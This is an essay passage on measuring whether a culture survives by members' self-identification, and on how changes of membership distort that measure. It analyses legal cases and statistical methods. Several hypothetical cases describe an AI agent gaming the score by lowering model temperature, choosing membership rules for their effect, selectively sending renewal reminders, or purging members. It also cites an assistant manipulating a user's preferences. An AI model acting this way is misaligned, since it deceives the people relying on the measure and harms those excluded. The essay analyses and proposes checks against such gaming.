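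If an organisation defers to its few members from a group, and those few dissent from the group's majority view, they can have a reason to keep others from the group out. Newcomers would probably hold the majority view and weaken the dissenters' influence. An authority that consults a panel of such dissenters and also lets them choose new panellists may keep getting the same answer.

Schraub nevertheless defends dissenters' right to speak, including in public and to outsiders. Majorities can be mistaken about their own oppression. In a 1976 article, the Black legal scholar Derrick Bell criticised civil rights lawyers for putting school desegregation ahead of what many Black families wanted. He faced a backlash, but the article became a founding text of critical race theory. A rule that members must not contradict their group in public would have suppressed it.

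Schraub says dissenters may argue for their view, but neither they nor their allies should treat listening to them as a replacement for listening to the group. In his example, the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing was considering in 1942 whether to end segregated seating in its cafeteria. Most Black employees wanted to end it, but some older ones didn't, and managers deliberately chose older employees who favoured segregation to represent the rest. Those employees reported the majority's view instead of their own, and the bureau eventually desegregated.

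Schraub's principle also applies to a panel of loyalists. In the example community, an agent seeking a high affirmation share would certify the elders, while a mining company might certify members who think the elders are too attached to the land. Neither panel is more authentic, since a view doesn't become the culture's true one by being more common, like the elders', or by being brave or unusual, like the dissenters'.

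Outsiders must know what most members think before they can tell whether a spokesperson is typical. Schraub also acknowledges that the issues a group treats as vital may be the ones that matter to its more powerful members. He sets that problem aside, but anyone measuring a culture would have to decide which disagreements to ask about.

### Weighting people by agreement

A statistical method can give some members' answers more weight than others', even if nobody names a spokesperson. Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published in 1986, gives more weight to the answers of people who agree more with everyone else. It addresses a problem for anthropologists, who often ask questions about a culture without knowing the correct answers. People who know the culture well should agree because they draw on the same knowledge, while people who guess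 should agree only by chance.

For questions with a yes or no answer, the method gives each person a competence score, D, usually between 0 and 1. A person knows the culture's answer with probability D and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of being right. The scores of two people, i and j, are connected to how often they agree:

2 × (fraction of questions they answer alike) − 1 = D(i) × D(j)

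The researcher finds the scores that best reproduce the agreement between every pair of people. Each person's answer then gets this weight:

weight = ln((1 + D) ÷ (1 − D))

Suppose a researcher asks 40 such questions of 20 members of the example community. Seventeen hold the conventional account of the culture. The other three are dissenters, the same 15% as in the community as a whole, and they share an account of their own that matches the conventional one on 25 questions and differs on 15. Everyone gives the answer of their own camp 90% of the time. Two people in the same camp then agree on 82% of questions on average, and two people in different camps on 58%. The method produces these scores:

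| | Conventional members | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 17 | 3 |
| Competence score | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Weight per person | 2.19 | 0.46 |
| Share of people | 85% | 15% |
| Share of total weight | 96.5% | 3.5% |

The dissenters are as consistent and as well informed about their own account as the others are about theirs. They lose more than three-quarters of their influence because there are few of them. The weighting can also reverse a majority. If eight conventional members join the three dissenters on a further question and say that women may lead ceremonies, the count is 11 to 9 in favour. The weighted totals are 18.9 for and 19.7 against, so under this method the culture counts as forbidding it.

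Defenders of the method would object that this example violates its assumptions. The theory assumes that the same answers are correct for everyone, that people answer independently, and that the questions cover one topic and are about equally difficult. To check the first assumption, researchers usually require the main pattern of agreement to be at least three times as large as the next largest, with no negative competence scores. In one of the original applications, women in a Guatemalan city agreed well enough about which diseases were contagious, but not about which needed hot or cold remedies, so the model didn't fit the second topic.

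The check detects a near-even split more reliably than a small minority. If eight of the 20 people were dissenters, the ratio would be about two, and the researcher would know something was wrong. With three dissenters, it would be more than five, and the sample would pass as a single culture. Later versions of the theory allow for several sets of correct answers, which would help if the researcher used them.

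A member's score also depends on how the questions are worded. The woman who thinks women should lead the ceremonies knows that the elders disagree. If the researcher asked what most people in the community believe, she could answer as accurately as anyone and get a high score. Her answers would count for less only if the researcher asked what she believes and treated her answer as a mistake. Cultural consensus theory is therefore reasonable for finding out when the community plants its crops, but unsuitable for asking members whether the culture is theirs, because that question has no shared correct answer.

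### Annotators who disagree

Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they pay people to label training data, for example by marking which comments are offensive. Some annotators click at random, and removing them improves the data. Developers commonly estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement and weight the labels accordingly, using a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates. Others take the majority's label or drop annotators who agree with the rest too rarely.

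OpenAI described one such screening process in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, selecting them partly by how well their judgements matched its researchers'. One guideline was 75% agreement about which texts were sensitive. The paper acknowledged that the contractors didn't represent everyone the model would affect.

A cutoff of 75% would remove all three dissenters from the sample of 20. On average, a dissenter agrees with the other 19 people about 61% of the time, and a conventional member does so about 78% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees with everyone about half the time, so their average makes them look like a more extreme dissenter. A developer can easily tell the two apart by comparing pairs of people, but not by looking only at each person's average, because the dissenters agree with one another 82% of the time and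 the random clicker doesn't agree especially often with anyone.

Developers can also preserve disagreement among annotators. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained models to predict each annotator's label separately instead of a single majority label. Across seven classification tasks, this worked as well as training on majority labels or better, so discarding minority labels wasn't necessary for accuracy. Gordon and colleagues (2022) introduced jury learning, in which a developer specifies which kinds of people should decide and in what proportions. Practitioners who chose their own juries chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications. Someone still has to choose the jury, but the choice is explicit, so other people can dispute it.

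### Language models as members

A language model can answer as a member of almost any group, which makes it the easiest spokesperson to obtain. Some researchers hope models can replace part of their fieldwork. A model used this way openly stands in for the group, unlike invented respondents in an online survey, who can be mistaken for real people. An agent could prompt a model to respond as 1,000 members of the example community and report the result as the affirmation share.

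A simulation can give the wrong share of yes answers even if the model's probabilities match the members' answers exactly. Suppose those probabilities are 70% for yes, 15% for "partly" and 15% for no. The result still depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, about 70% of the simulated members say yes. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which raises the share to 91.6%. At a temperature of 2 the share falls to 52%, and at 0 every simulated member says yes. The agent could therefore pass the test by lowering the temperature, which has nothing to do with the community.

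Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) tested whether language models flatten groups by comparing four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several identities, when a model was told to answer as a member, its answers were more like outsiders' imitations than real members' answers. The models' answers also varied less than people's.

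Wang and colleagues trace both problems to how models learn. Writers online seldom state their identity, so text that mentions a group often comes from people outside it. Training also rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours a group's most typical answer. Raising the temperature and describing the person differently reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

Giving a model more information about each person helps only partly. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) used extensive data about each member of an American survey panel to build "digital twins" of them. They ran 19 studies on both the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less. The detailed data made the twins better at reflecting differences between people but did little to improve estimates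 of the average. Twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate, which suggests they might do worst for dissenters.

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that the answers of the models they tested were strongly biased and varied too little on each topic, and that the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from one topic to the next. This makes the bias harder to correct than a consistent one, because an adjustment that improves a model's answers about religion could make its answers about family life worse. Companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better.

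AI agents imitate people best when they are built from interviews with those people. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to build an agent of each person. The agents matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents like these would preserve much more of the disagreement within a culture. But whoever builds them has to interview every member, and could ask then whether they still consider the culture theirs.

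## When a change of membership is legitimate

Cultures admitted, expelled and redefined members long before anyone measured self-identification, so a boundary change isn't manipulation in itself. A community may be fully entitled to make a change that leaves its affirmation share meaningless, so whether the share remains informative doesn't show whether the change was legitimate.

### The group's right to decide

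Article 33 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) entitles Indigenous peoples to decide their own identity and membership according to their customs and traditions, and to choose the members of their institutions by their own procedures. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution and isn't legally binding in itself.

One argument for letting a people decide who belongs to it is that a state with that power could outvote the people by adding voters. Many Sámi accuse Finland's highest administrative court of doing this. Members also share land and other resources, and they have to live with whoever joins.

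The declaration also limits the right. Article 33 ties it to custom. A people's customs may change, but an agent that invents a membership rule to reach a target can't easily rely on the article. Article 9 gives individuals, as well as peoples, a right to belong to an Indigenous community in accordance with its traditions. Article 34 requires a people's customs to respect international human rights standards, and Article 44 guarantees the declaration's rights equally to men and women, so a community can't defend a custom that treats women worse than men by citing Article 33 alone.

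### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

The Santa Clara Pueblo, a people in northern New Mexico, dates from around 1300. In the mid-1970s about 1,200 members lived on its land and about 150 lived elsewhere. Its council had passed a membership ordinance in 1939 with four rules:

- The children of two members are members.
- The children of a male member and a wife from outside are members.
- The children of a female member and a husband from outside are not.
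- Nobody can become a member by naturalisation.

Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their daughter Audrey grew up at the Pueblo, spoke its language, Tewa, and took part in religious ceremonies on the same terms as members. But she couldn't vote, hold secular office or inherit her mother's home, and she would have no right to stay there after her mother died. If her parents had never married, she would have been a member, because the Pueblo recognised the children of unmarried Santa Clara women.

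Julia Martinez first asked the Pueblo to recognise Audrey in 1946. From 1963 she petitioned the council repeatedly, tried to have her husband naturalised, and got a meeting of the entire Pueblo to discuss the rule. When none of this worked, she and Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny people equal protection of tribal laws.

The plaintiffs lost at trial. In *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico explained that the council had acted because a sudden increase in mixed marriages was straining the Pueblo's resources. Before 1939 such marriages were rare and the council considered each case separately, so any fixed rule broke with tradition. The preference for the father's line, however, had traditional roots.

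The Martinezes argued that the rule harmed the culture because it kept out children like Audrey and let in Santa Clara men's children who had grown up far away and knew neither the language nor the customs. The judge was willing to assume they were right, but he still thought that the people of Santa Clara should decide which values would help them survive, and that overruling them would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed, finding that the rule was recent and poorly identified who was culturally Santa Claran.

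In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to one. It held that the Pueblo was immune from such lawsuits and that the act let federal courts hear only challenges to a person's detention, so it never decided whether the ordinance was discriminatory. In a footnote, it said the law had long treated a tribe's right to define its membership as central to its existence as an independent political community. Justice Byron White dissented because he couldn't believe that Congress had meant to leave enforcement of the act's rights to the authorities accused of violating them; at Santa Clara, the council that made the rule also judged complaints about it.

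Indianz.com's *Turtle Talk Poll* reports that federal courts have repeatedly cited the decision when refusing to intervene in membership disputes. It also mentions that the Nooksack Tribe in Washington State was trying to remove 306 people from its rolls. If an agent gained influence over a tribal council and used it to change the membership, a federal court would be unlikely to intervene.

### How the Pueblo changed its rule

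The Pueblo itself eventually changed the rule. *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that members voted overwhelmingly for a new policy. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Membership; Regulation of Non-Members* (2025) records that the council repealed the 1939 ordinance on 18 December 2014. To become a member, a child born since then needs only one member parent, of either sex, and the approval of a majority of the council. Defenders of group control can point out that no court had to order the change, and critics can reply that it came 68 years after Julia Martinez's first request.

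People born earlier with one member parent face a longer process. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026) requires them to say whether they have lived at the Pueblo, how well they speak Tewa, how much they have taken part in Pueblo activities, and whether they have ever disobeyed the council. Someone whose grandmother was disadvantaged by the old rule can apply on behalf of dead relatives, one generation at a time. Successful adult applicants spend up to two years as conditional members, without a vote, and then return for an interview. The council can then admit them, extend the trial period once, or refuse them permanently, and no court can review its decision.

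A member who wants to give up membership also needs a majority vote of the council, and then has 30 days to move out and can never rejoin. A member who merely loses interest in the culture therefore stays on the Pueblo's roll, which makes the roll less prone to ethnic attrition than a census count.

The questions about language and participation are about how a person has lived. The question about obedience is closer to being about whether the person agrees with the leaders, and a council that gave it much weight would tend to admit people who approve of the culture's present form. Nothing suggests that the Pueblo is trying to raise a score, but a researcher who surveyed the people admitted this way should expect more favorable answers than applicants as a whole would give.

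### The individual's claim

A person who has lived in a culture and doesn't want to lose it has a claim that competes with the group's right. The most influential statement of that claim is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981). Lovelace lost her Indian status, and with it the right to live on the Tobique Reserve, when she married a man who wasn't an Indian. Canada admitted that the law needed reform but argued that it had to define who was an Indian to protect reserve land. The rule dated from 1869, when legislators considered non-Indian men a greater threat to that land than non-Indian women. Canada added that Indians themselves disagreed about changing the rule.

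The committee first asked whether Lovelace belonged to the minority, and it didn't treat Canadian law as decisive. In its view, a person normally belongs if she was born and raised on a reserve, has kept her ties with the community and wishes to maintain them. It accepted that a state may restrict who lives on a reserve to protect the people's resources and identity. But any restriction on someone who belongs must be reasonably and objectively justified and consistent with the person's other rights.

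Lovelace had been away for only a few years, her marriage had ended, and no such community existed off the reserve. The committee concluded that keeping her off the reserve was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. It didn't decide whether the law was also sex discrimination, though one member, Nejib Bouziri, wrote separately that it was.

Audrey Martinez would have passed the same test of belonging, since she grew up at the Pueblo, never broke her ties with it and wanted to stay. But her own people excluded her, whereas Canada's Parliament made the rule that excluded Lovelace, so the decision protects a person much more strongly against a state than against their own people's council. The Maliseet weren't united either. Lovelace was able to live on the reserve, against the band council's law, because dissident members had threatened to use force if the authorities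 tried to remove her. On Sunder's view of cultural dissent, a court that simply deferred to the council would be taking sides in that quarrel.

People who favour self-identification often cite the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, a 1989 treaty on Indigenous and tribal peoples, which makes self-identification "a fundamental criterion for determining the groups" it covers. The Asia Pacific Forum's manual for human rights institutions, *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, describes this as particularly important where a government refuses to recognise a people as Indigenous. Because the criterion concerns groups, a people can use it to insist that it exists, but a person can't use it to join that people simply by claiming to belong. The convention is therefore compatible with Article 33, and *Lovelace* is more useful to an individual whom a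 people has turned away.

### People who cross a boundary

In *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, a 1969 collection of essays, the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth and his colleagues described groups that stayed distinct although people kept moving between them. Anthropologists had often assumed that peoples stayed distinct because they had little contact with one another. Barth's introduction is the classic reply to critics who object to all large changes of membership on the ground that a culture can't survive having its people replaced.

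In Darfur, some Fur farmers who had built up herds of cattle took up the nomadic life of the Baggara Arabs and became Baggara. On the southern edge of Pathan territory, men who had lost their land joined Baluch tribes as followers of a chief, a position that was humiliating to a Pathan but respectable among the Baluch. The Yao, a hill people on the southern fringe of China, took in outsiders, mostly children whom they bought and adopted, amounting to as much as a tenth of the population per generation. If the Yao took in a tenth every generation, and the newcomers had as many children as everyone else, less than half of Yao ancestry would come from the original population after seven generations.

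Eriksen and Jakoubek complain in *Ethnic groups, boundaries and beyond* that scholars cite Barth's introduction ritually and seldom engage with its argument. Barth argued that a boundary depends on people treating certain differences as important and judging fellow members by shared standards. A newcomer who accepts those standards doesn't weaken the boundary. The differences that mark it can also change over time.

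Turnover alone, then, doesn't end a culture. But Barth's finding is about whether groups persist. A group can keep its name and boundary while most of its customs disappear, so a stable boundary doesn't prove that the group's culture has survived.

The people in Barth's examples, such as the Fur farmers, moved from one group to another for their own reasons, and their new neighbours judged them by how they lived. Nobody selected them for what they would say in a survey. His examples are therefore weak support for an agent that wants to replace half a community.

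### Voting on who can vote

If both the group and the individual have a claim, trying to decide fairly between them by a vote leads back to the democratic boundary problem. As the British lawyer Ivor Jennings put it in 1956, "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people".

One common answer, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular too, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. To avoid leaving anyone out, the vote would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be nearly everyone in the world. That would be impractical, and a culture could also lose control of its own name. Santa Clara's membership rule affected Audrey Martinez and other tribes, whose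 members may have to give up their existing membership to join the Pueblo. It could also affect any neighbour who wanted water from the Pueblo's land. If all of them could vote on who is a Santa Claran, they might outvote the Pueblo's own people, who number about 1,350.

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people the rules bind. This suits a state better, although the philosopher Arash Abizadeh has argued that a state's border controls also coerce foreigners, who should therefore have a say in them. At Santa Clara, the principle would have given a vote to Audrey and every other adult among the 150 to 200 non-members living there, because the council could expel non-members for breaking its ordinances. It might have taken the vote away from the 150 members who lived elsewhere. Many cultures have no territory or council and bind nobody, so the principle gives them no voters.

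Communities usually start with the membership roll they inherited and let the people on it revise it. The Pueblo did this in 2012. This method carries old injustices forward. For example, the people whom the 1939 ordinance had excluded depended on current members to vote them in.

A self-identification measure can work without a solution to the boundary problem. It needs a membership roll that nobody chose for the answers it would produce, even if that roll isn't perfectly just. A 1975 survey of Santa Clara's members would have unfairly left out Audrey Martinez, but it would still have accurately described the people it included.

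### The independence argument

This requirement is the basis of the main argument against changing the roll to raise the score:

1. A self-identification measure is evidence that a culture has continued only if the roll doesn't depend on the answers.
2. An optimizer that sets the roll in view of the answers makes the roll depend on them.
3. Therefore, the resulting score is not evidence that the culture has continued.

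The argument relies on the ordinary idea that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose an observer thinks a culture is equally likely to have continued or ended. Suppose also that, if nobody interferes with the membership roll, a culture that has continued passes the 80% test nine times out of ten, and one that has ended passes two times out of ten. A pass should then raise the observer's confidence in continuity from 50% to 82%.

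Now suppose an optimizer can turn a failure into a pass, by changing the roll, with probability r. The chances of passing become:

if the culture has continued: 0.9 + 0.1r

if the culture has ended: 0.2 + 0.8r

| Optimizer's chance of rescuing a failing score | Confidence in continuity after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 50% |

The conclusion is strictly true only if the optimizer always succeeds. If it sometimes doesn't, a pass is still weak evidence. A failure is as informative as before, because the optimizer reduces the chance of failing by the same proportion in both cases. When a failure is still possible, it should lower the observer's confidence to 11%.

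These figures are based on the assumption that an optimizer can raise the measure as easily for a culture that has ended as for one that has continued, which is probably too pessimistic. If 700 of 1,000 members answer yes, the optimizer has to exclude 125 people to reach 80%. If only 300 answer yes, it has to exclude 625, and someone might notice an exclusion that large.

### Testing the premises

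Premise 1 is too strict if it means that membership and answers must be completely unrelated. Research on ethnic attrition shows that people who stop caring about a culture tend to leave it, so in every real culture the answers affect who counts as a member. If that were enough to make a measure worthless, we could learn nothing about a people's survival from any census.

The premise is more plausible as a matter of degree. A score is better evidence the less a person's membership depends on how they would answer, or the better the observer can correct for that dependence. Ordinary departures distort a score, but the target doesn't affect them. If the elders of the example community raise the target from 80% to 90%, people won't drift away any faster, but an optimizer would exclude another 98 people.

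Premise 2 depends on what it means to set a roll "in view of" the answers. A clerk who has read every survey response and then deletes the names of dead people has seen the answers without using them. Hiding the answers from an agent doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them, because it can predict many of them from who attends the ceremonies and what people say at meetings.

An agent can also use the answers without judging any individual. Suppose the example community has never written down its membership rule, and an agent tries four reasonable definitions on the same survey:

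| Definition of a member | Affirmation share |
|---|---|
| Lives in the community | 68% |
| Has a parent from the community | 71% |
| Speaks the language | 79% |
| Attended a ceremony in the past year | 84% |

The agent recommends defining membership by attendance. This definition is easy to defend and doesn't refer to a person's opinions, but the agent chose it because of how people answered, and would have recommended a different definition if that one had scored higher. Premise 2 therefore has to cover the choice of a rule as well as its application.

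The conclusion also does not show that the culture has ended. In the calculation, if an optimizer was certain to obtain a pass, the pass leaves the observer's estimate at 50%, where it started.

### Creeds

A more serious objection to premise 1 is that some beliefs are conditions of membership. A church may require its members to believe in the resurrection. Its membership roll then depends by design on what people say they believe, and it isn't cheating if it turns away people who don't believe.

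A church is entitled to require its members to believe in the resurrection, but the share of members who believe in it will then always be 100%, so that figure can't show how the church is doing. An observer could instead count the members, or ask them about something that isn't a condition of membership, such as whether they recognise the church in its present form as theirs.

That second approach works only while the two sets of questions stay separate. Suppose a church has 400 members, all of whom accept its twelve articles of faith. When asked whether the church in its present form is theirs, 340 (85%) say yes. The other 60 object to the way the bishop runs it. The bishop then adds a thirteenth article requiring members to accept the bishop's authority. The 60 refuse and lose their membership. The share who say yes rises to 100%, because a disagreement that the measure used to record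 is now a ground for exclusion.

Articles added after the original ones can also count, since churches have often written creeds in response to a quarrel. In 325 the Council of Nicaea declared that the Son was of one substance with the Father, a phrase aimed at the followers of the priest Arius. Arius and two bishops who refused to accept the creed went into exile. Many Christians would say the council was defining what the church had always believed, and would reject any comparison with the imaginary bishop.

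An observer can interpret the numbers without settling that dispute. Even if the council was right about the doctrine and entitled to exclude Arius, agreement among those who remained wouldn't show that the argument had persuaded anyone. The quarrel in fact went on for decades.

### Four questions about a change

Four questions can help to judge a particular boundary change:

- Who made it?
- Would it have happened without the measure?
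- Did it depend on how people were likely to answer?
- Could the people it affected appeal?

Some invented cases, each starting from the example community with its 700 yeses among 1,000 members, show how the questions work:

| Case | Who made it? | Would it have happened anyway? | Did it depend on likely answers? | Could people appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers' children | The members | Yes | No | Yes |
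| Language test | The members, on an agent's advice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Renewal reminders | An agent | No | Yes | No |
| Split | The people who left | Yes | No | They may return |

After twenty years of argument, a culture's members vote to admit the adult children of women who married outside it. A hundred people join, 60 of whom identify with the culture, and the share of members who do so falls from 70% to 69.1%. An agent trying to raise the score would have advised against the change. It looks legitimate on all four questions, and the new score measures self-identification as faithfully as the old one did.

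An agent notices that 160 of a community's members don't speak its language, and that only 20 of those 160 answer yes to the self-identification question. It recommends a language requirement, and the members adopt it in a free vote and set up an appeals panel. All 160 leave the roll, and the share who answer yes rises to 81%. Members may have good reasons to want a language requirement, and an outsider has no obvious right to overrule them. But the agent picked this requirement for its effect on the score, so the community can't use the higher score as evidence that its culture is healthier.

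In a hypothetical community, membership lapses unless people renew it every five years. At each renewal a fifth of the members forget, regardless of whether they identify with the culture. Without interference, the share of members who say they identify with it would stay at 70%. But an agent in charge of the mailing list sends reminders only to the forgetful members it expects to say yes, and all of them renew. The share rises to 74.5% after one renewal, 78.5% after two and 82% after three. The community chose the renewal rule long ago and the agent follows it exactly, so anyone who examined only the rule would find nothing wrong.

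In a split, all 150 dissenters and 100 of the hybrid members leave to found their own community. Nobody pushed them out, and they can come back. The share rises to 93.3%. This isn't manipulation, but the rise is a composition effect and doesn't show that anyone has grown fonder of the culture. A change of membership can pass the questions about gaming and still leave the scores before and after it not comparable.

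In these cases, who made the change and whether people could appeal mostly affect whether it was fair. How much the score tells us depends on whether the change would have happened anyway and whether it depended on people's likely answers. The law that excluded Lovelace shows that a change can be unfair without being an attempt to manipulate a score. A state imposed it on her people, and Canada's Supreme Court had already upheld it in another woman's case, but Parliament wasn't trying to raise any measure of Maliseet identity and didn't select women by their opinions. The 1939 ordinance at Santa Clara likewise had nothing to do with a score, although the people it excluded could complain only to the council that had passed it.

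Finding out what would have happened without the measure is often hard, because people have several motives at once. Minutes of old meetings may help. If they show that members were debating a language requirement before anyone proposed to measure identification, the measure probably wasn't the only reason for adopting it.

Investigators could test an AI agent in a way they can't test a human official, by giving a copy of the agent the same records without the 80% target and seeing whether it recommends the same change. They could also swap the survey answers of two otherwise similar members, one of whom the agent had recommended removing, and see whether it now recommends removing the other instead. Passing both tests wouldn't be conclusive, because training might have taught the agent to pursue such scores even when nobody mentions one, or to infer people's answers from other records.

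The value of an appeal depends on who hears it. White's objection to the Santa Clara council applies to any body that judges its own rules, and it would be stronger if the same agent advised both the council and the appeals panel. An outside court is more independent, but it may impose its own idea of the culture, as the trial judge feared. A panel of members who had no part in the original decision would partly meet both objections. Even a good panel can help only people who know that their status has changed. In the renewal case, a member who never got a reminder might not find out that her membership had lapsed until she next tried to vote.

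## Measures that hold when membership changes

A community that wants to keep using the affirmation share could calculate it differently, give someone else control of the membership roll, or change the agent's goal.

### Following the original cohort

Clinical trials face a similar problem. If a drug makes the weakest patients so ill that they stop taking it, comparing only the patients who finish makes the drug look better than it is. Statisticians therefore usually analyse all patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took the drug.

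The example community could also survey everyone on its roll at a fixed date, the original cohort, for the rest of their lives, even if they leave the roll. If an agent expels the 150 dissenters, the share of yeses on the current roll rises to 82.4%, but the cohort still has 700 yeses among 1,000 people, or 70%. Expulsion can't raise the cohort's share unless it changes somebody's answer, and admitting converts doesn't affect it. In the earlier case where the expulsions also put off 50 supporters and the agent admitted converts to reach 80%, the cohort's share would have fallen to 65%.

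The survey has to reach people who may want nothing more to do with the community. If the expelled dissenters don't reply and the researcher leaves them out, the share is 82.4% again. The researcher could instead report a range, from 70% if all the missing people would have said no to 85% if all would have said yes. An agent that knows the starting date in advance can purge the roll before then, so the safest list is one from before anyone proposed the measure.

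Even a perfect cohort survey has a narrower scope than the original measure. It counts a man who moved to the city and no longer considers himself a member as a no until he dies, but it never counts a woman who joined later and spent ten years learning the language.

The cohort also ages. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 are over 60, and 340 of them say yes, compared with 360 of the 600 younger people. Once the older group has died, the share falls from 70% to 60%, though nobody has changed their mind. Eventually everyone in the cohort will have died, so the community needs a rule for who succeeds them.

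The obvious successors are the cohort's children, but the community would have to decide which children count, so using a cohort only delays the membership question by one generation. Suppose half of the 1,000 marry outsiders and every couple has two children. The next generation then has 500 children with two parents from the cohort and 1,000 with one. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second say yes, the next generation passes the test at 80% when the rule requires two parents, and fails at 60% when it requires one.

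The community could instead start a new cohort from its current roll every 25 years, but an agent could then shape the roll before each new start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a similar problem for AI systems that serve one person whose preferences change. In their example, an assistant can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, but once converted he would want the assistant to keep showing him conspiracies. An assistant that goes by his preferences at each moment will convert him, because his later approval soon outweighs his first objection. One that goes by his initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one. Asking him again periodically doesn't necessarily help, since by then he may sincerely ask to stay as he is. People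 who remain after 25 years of purges may likewise sincerely endorse the culture the purges produced.

### Publishing entry and exit effects

A community could keep its ordinary roll and publish the attitude change, exit effect and entry effect separately. In the case with 150 expulsions and 150 converts, readers would see from the attitude change of −5.9 points that support had fallen among the people who stayed.

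An agent rewarded only for attitude change can game the measure, which counts only stayers, by affecting who stays. If the agent foresees that the quarrel will put off 50 supporters, it can expel them along with the dissenters. The remaining 800 people include 650 who said yes before and still do, so attitude change is zero instead of −5.9. Losing the 50 supporters lowers the exit effect instead, but that is still +11.3 because most of the people who left were dissenters.

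This calculation needs people's answers recorded by name, and an agent planning a purge could use those records. Someone other than the agent should therefore hold them and publish only the totals.

Separate figures are less help when people move from one culture to another and raise the average of both. Stander and Stander proposed a correction for this in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon* (2020). It compares people according to the group in which they started. The researcher builds a transition matrix, a table giving the probability that a member of each old group ends up in each new one, and then calculates:

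corrected change for a group = (sum, over all new groups, of the probability of moving there × that group's new average) − the old group's old average

A researcher who knows what happened to each individual can use the matrix to follow individuals instead of groups. Stander and Stander describe an island with three birds in the north, weighing 1, 2 and 3 units, and three in the south, weighing 4, 5 and 6. When the bird weighing 4 flies north, the average weight rises from 2 to 2.5 in the north and from 5 to 5.5 in the south. Following each bird gives a corrected change of zero in both places. They point out that redrawing the line between north and south would have changed the averages in the same way, so the method applies when a group is redefined as well as when individuals move between groups.

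Stander and Stander's medical example uses 3,147 breast cancer patients whom earlier researchers had classified under both an old and a new staging system. The new system moved 323 of the 1,553 patients in stage 2 to stage 3. Stander and Stander then imagine a later treatment after which 85% of stage 2 patients and 52% of stage 3 patients, as newly defined, survive for five years. Under the old system, 82.9% of stage 2 patients had survived, so stage 2 survival seems to have risen by 2.1 points. But about 21% of the patients the old system put in stage 2 would now be in stage 3. Weighting the new survival rates by the 79% who stay and the 21% who move gives 78.1%, a fall of 4.8 points.

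The correction is less reliable when it uses group averages like these. Relabelling couldn't have affected the survival of the original 3,147 patients, but applying the correction to them gives a fall of 2.4 points for the old stage 2 and a rise of 6.7 for the old stage 3. The patients who moved were healthier than others in stage 3, but the formula assigns them the stage 3 average. Part of the loss in the treatment example may therefore come from the correction.

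The same thing happens when an agent moves the example community's 150 hybrid members into the neighbouring culture, a move that raised both scores earlier. The corrected change is zero for both when calculated from individual records, but −1.2 points for the community and +2.3 for the neighbour when calculated from averages alone.

The method also assumes that the total population stays the same, so it cannot account for someone expelled from every culture. Adding a group for people who belong nowhere would solve this if researchers kept surveying them. With complete records, the corrected figure for a culture is then the change in its original cohort, and it has the same problem with births and deaths. When there are no records, Stander and Stander suggest estimating the matrix or asking experts, and trying several versions. An agent that supplied the estimates could choose the version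 that suited it.

### Judging by the worst boundary

The community could calculate the share under every defensible boundary and report the lowest, without settling who belongs. Suppose 100 estranged former members live nearby and would all answer no. Including them gives 700 yeses among 1,100 people, or 63.6%. If the agent expels the 150 dissenters, the share on the current roll improves, but the dissenters are now former members too, so the lowest share is still 63.6%. The agent therefore gains nothing by recommending the definition that scores highest. To reach 80% on the wider boundary, it needs 880 yeses, which gives it a reason to make peace with the people who left.

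The lowest share depends heavily on who writes the list of boundaries, and people can give respectable reasons for changing the list in ways that raise or lower it. An agent that persuades the community to remove the boundary that includes former members raises the lowest share to 70%. A critic who adds a boundary that includes everyone with a grandparent from the community lowers it to 36.8%, because this brings in 900 people who have never thought about whether they belong and answer no.

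*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) discusses a related problem in designing AI systems that preserve people's ability to pursue their goals. If a designer has to list the goals a person might have, mistakes and manipulation can distort the list, for example when one goal appears in many slight variations. The paper considers counting every possible state of the world as a goal, so that the designer doesn't have to choose which goals to list.

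Counting every possible group of people as a boundary would not work here. One such group is a single dissenter, so the lowest share would always be 0%. The average share over all possible groups drawn from the original 1,000 people is exactly 70%, the same as for the full list, so somebody would still have to decide who was on that list.

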